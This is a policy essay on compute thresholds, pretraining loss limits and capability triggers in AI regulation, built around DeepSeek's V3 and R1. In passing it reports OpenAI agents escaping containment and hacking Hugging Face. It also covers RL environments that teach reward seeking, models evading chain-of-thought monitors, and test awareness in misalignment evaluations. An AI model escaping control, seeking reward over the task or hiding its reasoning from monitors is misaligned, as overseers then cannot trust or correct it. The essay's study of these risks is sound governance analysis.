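California has no one-third rule. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used, or intends to use, to train a frontier model. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model therefore probably does not become a frontier developer.

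The law is harder to apply when two companies each contribute a large share of the compute. Suppose one pretrains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP is over the threshold, but neither company passed it alone. The definition of a frontier model supports adding the two amounts, while the definition of a frontier developer suggests looking at each company separately. A regulator or court might have to decide whether anyone is responsible for such a model.

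### RL's growing share of chip-hours

Lambert compares the chip-hours that three models used for pretraining and RL. Reflection's model Beam used more chips for RL than for pretraining. Inkling 2 Small is from Thinking Machines, another AI company.

| Model | Released | Pretraining (chip-hours) | RL (chip-hours) | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
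| Beam | October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | About 0.11 million (estimate) | About 0.44 million | About 4 times (estimate) |

Beam's ratio is a minimum because its pretraining took less than the four weeks Lambert used in the calculation. The ratio for Inkling 2 Small is less certain because Thinking Machines reported that pretraining took under three days but not how many chips it used. Lambert assumed about 1,500. If pretraining took a full three days on 2,048 chips, the number used for RL, the ratio would be 3. With 1,000 chips, it would be about 6.

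Three models are too few to establish an industry average, but estimates for whole companies are consistent with them. Lambert reproduces a SemiAnalysis chart of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute. Pretraining's share falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training and RL rises from 5% to 55%. The later figures are estimates.

Those shares imply almost eight times as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. But the legal thresholds apply to one model at a time, and that ratio cannot be applied to a single model, because a company may run many post-training experiments that never lead to a release, or post-train the same base several times.

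### Why RL's share is smaller in FLOP

Chip-hours measure how long the chips were in use, not how many operations they performed. Lambert notes that RL spends much of its time generating answers, so its share of FLOP is smaller than its share of chip-hours.

In pretraining, a chip can process thousands of tokens at once because the whole text already exists. When a model writes an answer, it must finish each token before starting the next. The chip must fetch the active weights from memory at every step, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Generating many answers in parallel helps, but a few very long answers can leave other chips idle.

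R1-Zero shows how large the difference can be. DeepSeek generated about 5.3 million answers during the run. Suppose they averaged 8,000 tokens, or 42 billion tokens in total. Each token takes about 2N operations to generate, another 2N for the reference copy of the model to calculate its probability, and 6N for the model to learn from it. With 37 billion active parameters,

C ≈ 10 × (37 × 10⁹) × (42 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10²² FLOP.

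By this estimate, training R1-Zero took about 0.5% of the FLOP used to pretrain V3-Base, but 3.8% as many chip-hours. On these assumptions, the chips performed useful operations at about an eighth of their pretraining rate. Doubling the assumed length of the answers would raise the FLOP share only to about 1%. The true share is somewhat higher because the formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which becomes substantial in long answers.

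Newer training systems probably use their chips more fully. Much of Lambert's lecture is about ways to keep chips busy during RL, such as having some generate answers while others update the weights. The conversion from chip-hours to FLOP therefore differs between developers, and a regulator would need to know the utilisation for each stage.

### Adding RL to a pretraining run of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

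If RL takes r times as many operations as pretraining, the total for a model with DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute is

3.3 × 10²⁴ × (1 + r).

The table applies Lambert's three ratios to this pretraining run. The second column treats the chip-hour ratios as FLOP ratios, which probably overstates the totals. The last two columns assume the chips perform useful operations more slowly during RL than during pretraining.

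| RL chip-hours relative to pretraining | Total at the same rate | Total at half the rate | Total at an eighth of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 1.7 times | 8.9 × 10²⁴ | 6.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 times | **1.65 × 10²⁵** | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |

Only the total in bold crosses the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and none comes near 10²⁶. This model would need about twice as many operations for RL as for pretraining to cross the European threshold. With four times as many chip-hours for RL as for pretraining, it would cross only if the chips ran at no less than slightly over half their pretraining rate. A regulator therefore couldn't tell from chip-hours alone whether the model crosses the threshold.

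For some models, pretraining no longer dominates the compute count. It accounts for at least 95% of the total in the first row. In the last row, it accounts for 20% if the chips run at the same rate in pretraining and RL, and 67% if they run at an eighth of the pretraining rate during RL.

The table does not give totals for Beam or Inkling 2 Small themselves because their pretraining runs were different. Inkling 2 Small probably stays well below 10²⁵ FLOP despite its high ratio. Lambert's figures put its total at about 0.55 million chip-hours. Even at 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per chip, about three times the rate in DeepSeek's pretraining, that would be only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

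It is less clear whether Beam's two stages reached 10²⁵ FLOP. They took up to 11.2 million chip-hours, which would be enough if each chip averaged 2.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. DeepSeek exceeded that rate in pretraining on older chips, but Reflection's chips may have run well below it during RL.

Counting compute from every training stage also makes a threshold harder to avoid. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan warned a limit on pretraining loss would encourage developers to use more RL on smaller base models, or even to move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. A compute threshold that covered only pretraining would create the same incentive.

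### Compute spent on other models

A cumulative compute count is harder to define when one model learns from others. According to Lambert, DeepSeek V4 and other recent models learned from specialist models.

Suppose the base takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, each of ten specialists adds 30% of that amount, and the final stage adds 10%. Counting only the training that changed the final model's weights gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including the specialists gives 1.35 × 10²⁵, which is over the European threshold.

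There is a good case for counting the specialists' compute under the European definition, because the developer trained them to improve the final model. California's count covers modifications to the model, and training a separate specialist is less clearly a modification. Some specialists may also be useful products, so a developer might argue that their compute should count towards the specialists instead of the final model.

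Synthetic data raises a similar problem. The 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for Dev3 and its distilled models contain about 4.3 billion tokens. At 2N operations per token, generating them took roughly 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain V3-Base. Even if DeepSeek discarded nine answers for every one it kept, the figure would be 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The European recital mentions generating data but not training the model that generates it, so the compute legally counted for a distilled model can stay low however much was used to train its teacher.

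Even an accurate total would not show how a developer divided compute between pretraining and RL. Two models could each use 10²⁵ FLOP, one with 9.5 × 10²⁴ for pretraining and 5 × 10²³ for RL, and the other with 4 × 10²⁴ for pretraining and 6 × 10²⁴ for RL. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, the gain from RL depended on how much pretraining came before it, so there is no reason to expect these two models to be equally capable.

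Models with the same base and the same amount of RL can differ in capability too. If DeepSeek had spent R1's RL compute mainly on software engineering, R1 would probably have had different strengths with the same total compute.

### Anthropic's compute disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some with much less. They include models that advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Leading developers usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons.

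The figure includes post-training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification by McCandlish that it covers RL. This makes the disclosure much more informative, because a figure for pretraining alone would not rule out that RL had taken the models over the threshold. It is less clear whether the figure includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which a European count would include.

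"Most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, says that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and guesses that several Opus models used less. If so, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under California law because of its largest models, but those Opus models would not be frontier models, however capable they are.

Anthropic's explanation is that algorithms have improved. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks recent capability gains have come mostly from better algorithms, which has made total training compute a much worse guide to capability than pretraining loss. He also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, though it would still need large amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

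More efficient algorithms pose a different problem from the growth of post-training, because they reduce the operations needed for the same result. More RL adds operations to a model's total, so a cumulative count includes it, even if capability rises disproportionately. Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods in 2026 had about the same effect as tripling compute. If so, a developer could use only 10²⁶ FLOP to match a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶. Adding every stage of post-training to the count would not correct for this.

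RL cannot have caused the fall in Anthropic's pretraining losses, so the fall supports the distinction. The losses alone do not show how much of the improvement came from efficiency, since Anthropic may also have used more compute. Efficiency and RL also overlap as causes, because developers can make RL more efficient.

In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature recognized that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Anthropic's disclosure concerns a different gap in the law, because some of the models below the threshold were at the frontier when the company released them.

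According to IT之家, McCandlish also blames reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold for leaving an incident involving Hugging Face outside the law. The incident is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than the disclosure, because a lower compute threshold might not have made the incident reportable. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, and that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold may refer to the seriousness of the harm, not to training compute. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the law focuses on catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or causing at least $1 billion in damage.

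## Deciding what should trigger obligations and new evaluations

A rule for powerful AI models has to define what first brings a model or developer under it and what later requires a new evaluation. Lawmakers could use training compute, developer size, pretraining loss or measured capability. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a good test of each option because they share a base but their scores on AIME 2024 differ by 40 points.

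### Compute as a first filter

A compute threshold will nearly always put V3 and R1 in the same category. Pretraining their base took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and R1's later training added at most about 5%, so only a threshold between roughly 3.3 and 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could separate them. The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is above both.

Thresholds like this date from a time when pretraining drove most progress. OpenAI increased pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, and was a reasonable guide to capability.

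Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute predicts risk poorly. She pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones and to techniques that improve a model after pretraining. Comparisons of models built on the same base support her second point, since R1 improved far more in mathematics than one would expect from its extra compute.

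Heim and Koessler's first filter doesn't depend on a close link between compute and risk, because evaluations determine what happens next. If a filter selects both V3 and R1, the evaluations can show how they differ. Selecting both may even be right when the weights are public, because anyone who downloads the weaker model can train it further.

The filter fails when it misses both models, because then nobody has to evaluate either. The AI Act partly remedies this. If someone notices a model below the threshold, the European Commission can still designate it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its benchmark results and number of users.

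### A lower threshold

机器之心 reports that Anthropic has urged lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. The change could cover some of the frontier Claude models that fall below the current American threshold of 10²⁶. It would not cover V3 or R1, which are both below 10²⁵.

A lower threshold also goes out of date. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about two years of progress, since 3² is 9. Hooker proposed thresholds that change as the field does, for example by covering a fixed top percentage of each year's models. California's law uses a slower process, in which a state agency recommends changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

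A lower threshold also covers more companies, including some far behind the frontier. Anthropic's proposal avoids much of this problem by applying only to large developers, so its coverage depends partly on the size of the company.

### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) for regulating companies based on their own characteristics, such as how much they spend on AI research and development. Many important duties, including protecting model weights and controlling how staff use unreleased models, concern the whole company anyway. New York's revenue test for "large frontier developers" partly follows this approach.

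Under such a rule, V3 and R1 would have the same status because DeepSeek made both. DeepSeek could not avoid its duties by moving compute from one training stage to another, or by improving a small base instead of pretraining a large one.

The results are less consistent when two developers build on one base. Alibaba and the university researchers who made s1-32B both post-trained Qwen2.5-32B. A rule based on the developer's size would cover Alibaba and leave out the researchers, even if their model were more dangerous. Supporters of such a rule can reply that a small group rarely reaches the frontier first. That is less reassuring for open bases, because distillation lets a small group add abilities cheaply once a stronger model exists.

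Company size also can't determine when a particular model needs testing. A large developer may release dozens of updates a year, most of them harmless, so a company-based rule still needs a measure of how much each model has changed.

### Pretraining loss

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and stay within each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to exceed it. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

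Loss has several advantages as a trigger. According to 机器之心, Pachocki argues that it summarises broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. A falling loss can also be an early sign of abilities that nobody has tested for yet, and developers can measure it before RL begins. Loss also improves when a developer finds a more efficient algorithm, while a compute total doesn't reflect the change. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considers loss much better than compute for this reason.

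*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's forecast that further transformative abilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's latest internal model is at 0.732. If its loss falls by 0.156 a year, the rate Cotra and Denain fitted to the 2026 models, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. If the forecast is right, developers have until early 2027 to agree on a limit.

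Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports common limits, and Ajeya Cotra of METR calls loss a natural measure to set limits around. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also support a limit on loss in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), but think other ways of slowing AI development would work better.

V3 and R1 have the same pretraining loss, so a limit on that loss would either allow both or stop the developer before it could make either. Such a limit is useful if the base model already has the dangerous ability, because it applies before anyone can elicit that ability, but it is much less useful if post-training creates the ability.

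A limit that applies to several companies requires a common unit, such as loss per byte. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token and makes its models look closer to any fixed limit. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

#### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out gains from RL. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on AECI.

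Pachocki acknowledges this gap, and Larsen and colleagues reply that the gap makes a loss limit incomplete but not harmful. They also think existing bases may be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a loss limit would not hold back progress for long.

Ivanov infers from the trend among open-weight models with equal loss that a cap might at most halve the pace of progress. The effect on closed models could be smaller if a cap made developers put all their effort into post-training.

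Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside. It could, for example, add a second training objective or use a method that doesn't predict one token at a time. Neither change necessarily weakens the finished model, and customers don't pay for low loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a developer that wanted a lower capability score, by contrast, would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

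Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the training code and data, and train the model briefly to recover any ability the developer had hidden. They expect auditors to catch blatant cheating, but concede that it may be unclear what counts as cheating, since a developer can have good reasons to change its training objective or tokenizer.

The third objection is that a limit would push developers towards smaller bases with heavier RL, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic trains models on thousands of RL environments, which are sets of tasks and scoring rules. If an environment rewards the wrong behaviour, heavy training can teach the model to seek a high score instead of doing the task. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Anthropic's evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

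Kaplan also compares four Claude models that entered post-training in the same batch, using an automated test of misaligned behaviour in which lower scores are better. The scores fall as the base gets larger and stronger:

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

This evidence only weakly supports the objection. Kaplan calls it preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may be the only reason it behaved better. With four models, the scores would fall in exactly this order by chance one time in 24. The models also differ in their base, while the objection concerns the amount of RL. Testing the objection properly would require models built on the same base with different amounts of RL.

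vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, ran a test closer to that on Olmo 3. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, and OpenAI had developed the method. They took versions of one model from different points in its RL and taught each, through invented documents, what its grader liked and what another authority liked, such as users or the law. They then tracked which of the two the model tried to please as RL went on. Apollo Research and OpenAI had found an effect of RL on this preference, but vigji found none in Olmo 3. That is one replication on a small open model, so it doesn't show that the much heavier RL at leading developers is safe.

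OpenAI worries that stronger pretraining carries its own risk, because better base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. According to 机器之心, Kaplan accepts that OpenAI's models can do more tasks without written reasoning as loss falls, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning better than earlier models. Kaplan expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the evidence needed to tell whether heavier RL or stronger pretraining is the greater danger.

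Neither side's loss figures address the possibility that developers could keep inventing better training methods under a limit without using them. Lorica mentions this concern. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could then advance very quickly if it broke the limit or if the limit ended. They still favour a limit because it would provide more time, and would prefer one that also restricted research into better pretraining.

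### Capability scores

Of these options, only a capability threshold can reliably separate V3 from R1, because it is based on measurements of the finished models. It also works when a model learns from a stronger one, because it doesn't depend on whose compute produced the ability.

Some developers already specify dangerous capabilities in advance and then test for them, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One kind of test simulates a large part of an attack from start to finish. To assess biological weapons risk, for example, evaluators can ask novices to simulate the attack's core steps with and without the model, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

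A general index can hide a large change in one skill, as ECI did with R1's 2025 update. A rule about cyberattacks should therefore use cyber tests, with ECI as a check on general progress.

Any threshold will also misclassify some models near it. Suppose duties begin at 150 points, a model's true score is 151 and the standard error is 1 point. The measured score will be below 150 about 16% of the time. If the developer has to act at a measured score of 148 instead, the chance of missing this model falls to about 0.1%, but some less capable models will also need a full evaluation.

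A larger problem is that a score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, and a better test setup may later reveal more. This matters most for AI research skills, which Kinniment and colleagues find increasingly hard to measure.

A developer also can't score a finished model until training ends, and by then its staff may already be using the model to build the next one. Kaplan's argument that market pressure keeps developers honest about capability scores is weaker for internal models, because they have no customers who would notice a worse product.

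机器之心 reports that Kaplan would address these problems by combining measures, with loss as an early warning. After training, developers would track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that research still involves humans. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's who can test unreleased models. Kaplan also supports a waiting period after training, during which developers would not use a new frontier model for capability research.

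This combination would apply the same early warning to V3 and R1 and then separate them by their scores. Its weakness is the number of results developers and evaluators would have to interpret. A law would still have to specify which result triggers which duty.

### When gains come from outside pretraining

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that most planned AI laws assumed that larger pretraining runs would remain the way to build stronger models. The "pretraining frontier" is Caputo's term for the level of capability that pretraining alone can reach. Progress beyond it depends on methods such as long reasoning, which more companies can afford and which regulators find harder to observe. R1, whose later training was cheap, is an example.

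Caputo proposes requiring more transparency and looking for new technical bottlenecks that regulators can monitor. Transparency would help with same-base models. If DeepSeek had to report the fork point, the later training and the new test results, a regulator could identify R1 as a much stronger model without relying on its compute total. But the reports would have to be accurate, and a bottleneck is useful only while developers can't work around it.

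In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord distinguishes two uses of inference, the computation a model performs when it generates answers. Developers can use inference during training, as when R1-Zero generated millions of practice answers, and a law can count that computation toward the training total. Users can also pay for more inference after release, which raises performance without changing the weights. Ord argues that rapid growth in inference after release would undermine training-compute thresholds.

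A model's capability depends partly on how much inference it uses after release, so even a perfect record of its training isn't enough to determine how capable it will be. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, scores much higher in its thinking mode than in its non-thinking mode. An evaluation therefore has to state the largest token budget it covers, and a developer that later offers customers a much larger budget should have to test the model again.

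Ord sees one benefit in this kind of scaling. If a dangerous ability requires a lot of inference for each task, stealing or downloading the weights is not enough to use it widely. That protection weakens as computation gets cheaper, and it disappears if someone trains the ability into a model that needs fewer tokens.

### When an update needs a new evaluation

Full evaluations are too slow and expensive to repeat after every small change, so developers need a rule for when to repeat them. The early company frameworks set numerical triggers that used "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The companies have since replaced all four framework versions in this table.

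| Superseded framework | What prompted a new evaluation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Four times the effective compute, or three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than twice the effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Six times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Four times the effective compute in risky domains, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation |

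A threshold of a fourfold increase in raw compute would never have triggered a new evaluation of R1. A threshold based on effective compute could have, but the results of converting to effective compute vary widely by benchmark. The time limits were meant to catch improvements that a compute measure might miss.

Later frameworks rely more on judgement. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a further assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. This covers an update like V4-Flash's in July 2026, but the company decides what counts as "material". Anthropic's February 2026 framework introduced risk reports, due every three to six months.

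The European Union's Code of Practice (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, combines several triggers. Signatories run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, based on, for example, time, training or inference compute, or the tools a model can use. They must update their safety report when further post-training or other changes materially undermine its conclusions. For their most capable models, they must normally update it at least every six months.

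California requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", and large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies. Developers can therefore adapt the test to new training methods, but two companies could treat the same update differently.

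### Four updates below the trigger

Suppose a developer fully evaluates a model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The model solves 30% of the tasks on a test of hacking ability. The developer then releases four updates on the same base, six weeks apart. Each adds 6% of the original compute and raises the score by 8 points.

The rule requires a new full evaluation after a 10% increase in compute, a 10-point gain in score or six months. If the developer compares each update only with the version before it, no update reaches the compute or score trigger. The table compares that method with one that measures from the last fully evaluated version.

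| Version | Weeks since release | Score | Gain over previous version | Gain since last full evaluation | New evaluation under second method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 30% | – | – | Already done |
| Update 1 | 6 | 38% | 8 | 8 | No |
| Update 2 | 12 | 46% | 8 | 16 | Yes |
| Update 3 | 18 | 54% | 8 | 8 | No |
| Update 4 | 24 | 62% | 8 | 16 | Yes |

Under the first method, the score more than doubles without a new evaluation. The six-month limit would not require one until two weeks after the fourth update, when customers already have the stronger model. The total compute is only 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the model remains below the European threshold throughout.

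Under the second method, the developer must evaluate the second and fourth updates before releasing them. The compute trigger gives the same result, because the added compute reaches 12% at the second update and another 12% at the fourth. The developer still has to run the hacking test on every update, but this can be an automated test that takes little effort to run.

The screening test needs enough tasks to measure the gain reliably. With 200 tasks, the difference in scores between the original and the second update has a standard error of about 4.8 points if the two scores are independent. A true gain of 16 points would then be measured as less than 10 points about 11% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

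The rule should also depend on which weights a model was built from, instead of its product name. If the developer releases the third update under a new name, it should still be compared with the second. If the developer builds a coding model and a chat model from one base, each should be compared with its own most recent ancestor that had a full evaluation. Otherwise a developer could restart the count by renaming a model or creating a branch.

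A time limit is still necessary even when the weights don't change. Suppose a new scaffold raises the original model's score from 30% to 45%. Anyone with access to the old model can now do more with it than the first evaluation found, but a rule based on added training compute wouldn't apply, and neither would a rule that requires tests only for new versions.
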